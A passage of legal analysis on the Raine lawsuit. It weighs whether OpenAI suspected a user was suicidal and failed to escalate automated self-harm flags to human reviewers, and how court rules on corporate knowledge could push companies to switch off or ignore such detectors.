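The five questions have mixed answers in Raine. OpenAI had reason to suspect that some users were suicidal, but nobody has shown that an employee suspected Adam Raine was. The company could have escalated repeated flags and tested long conversations. Its possible motives for not doing so include cost, keeping users engaged, and avoiding a record that an employee had seen a crisis and failed to stop it. No public document shows that anyone kept the flags from human reviewers for any of these reasons, and concerns about privacy and false alarms would explain much of the same conduct. The decisive evidence would be a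 record of OpenAI discussing whether to send self-harm flags to a person and why it decided not to.

Courts will also affect how much companies choose to detect. A company can protect itself by switching off its detector if judges treat every unread flag as knowledge, or by making sure nobody reads the flags if judges treat no unread flag as knowledge. It would have less reason to do either if judges considered whether it made reasonable use of the flags, including by automatic means.
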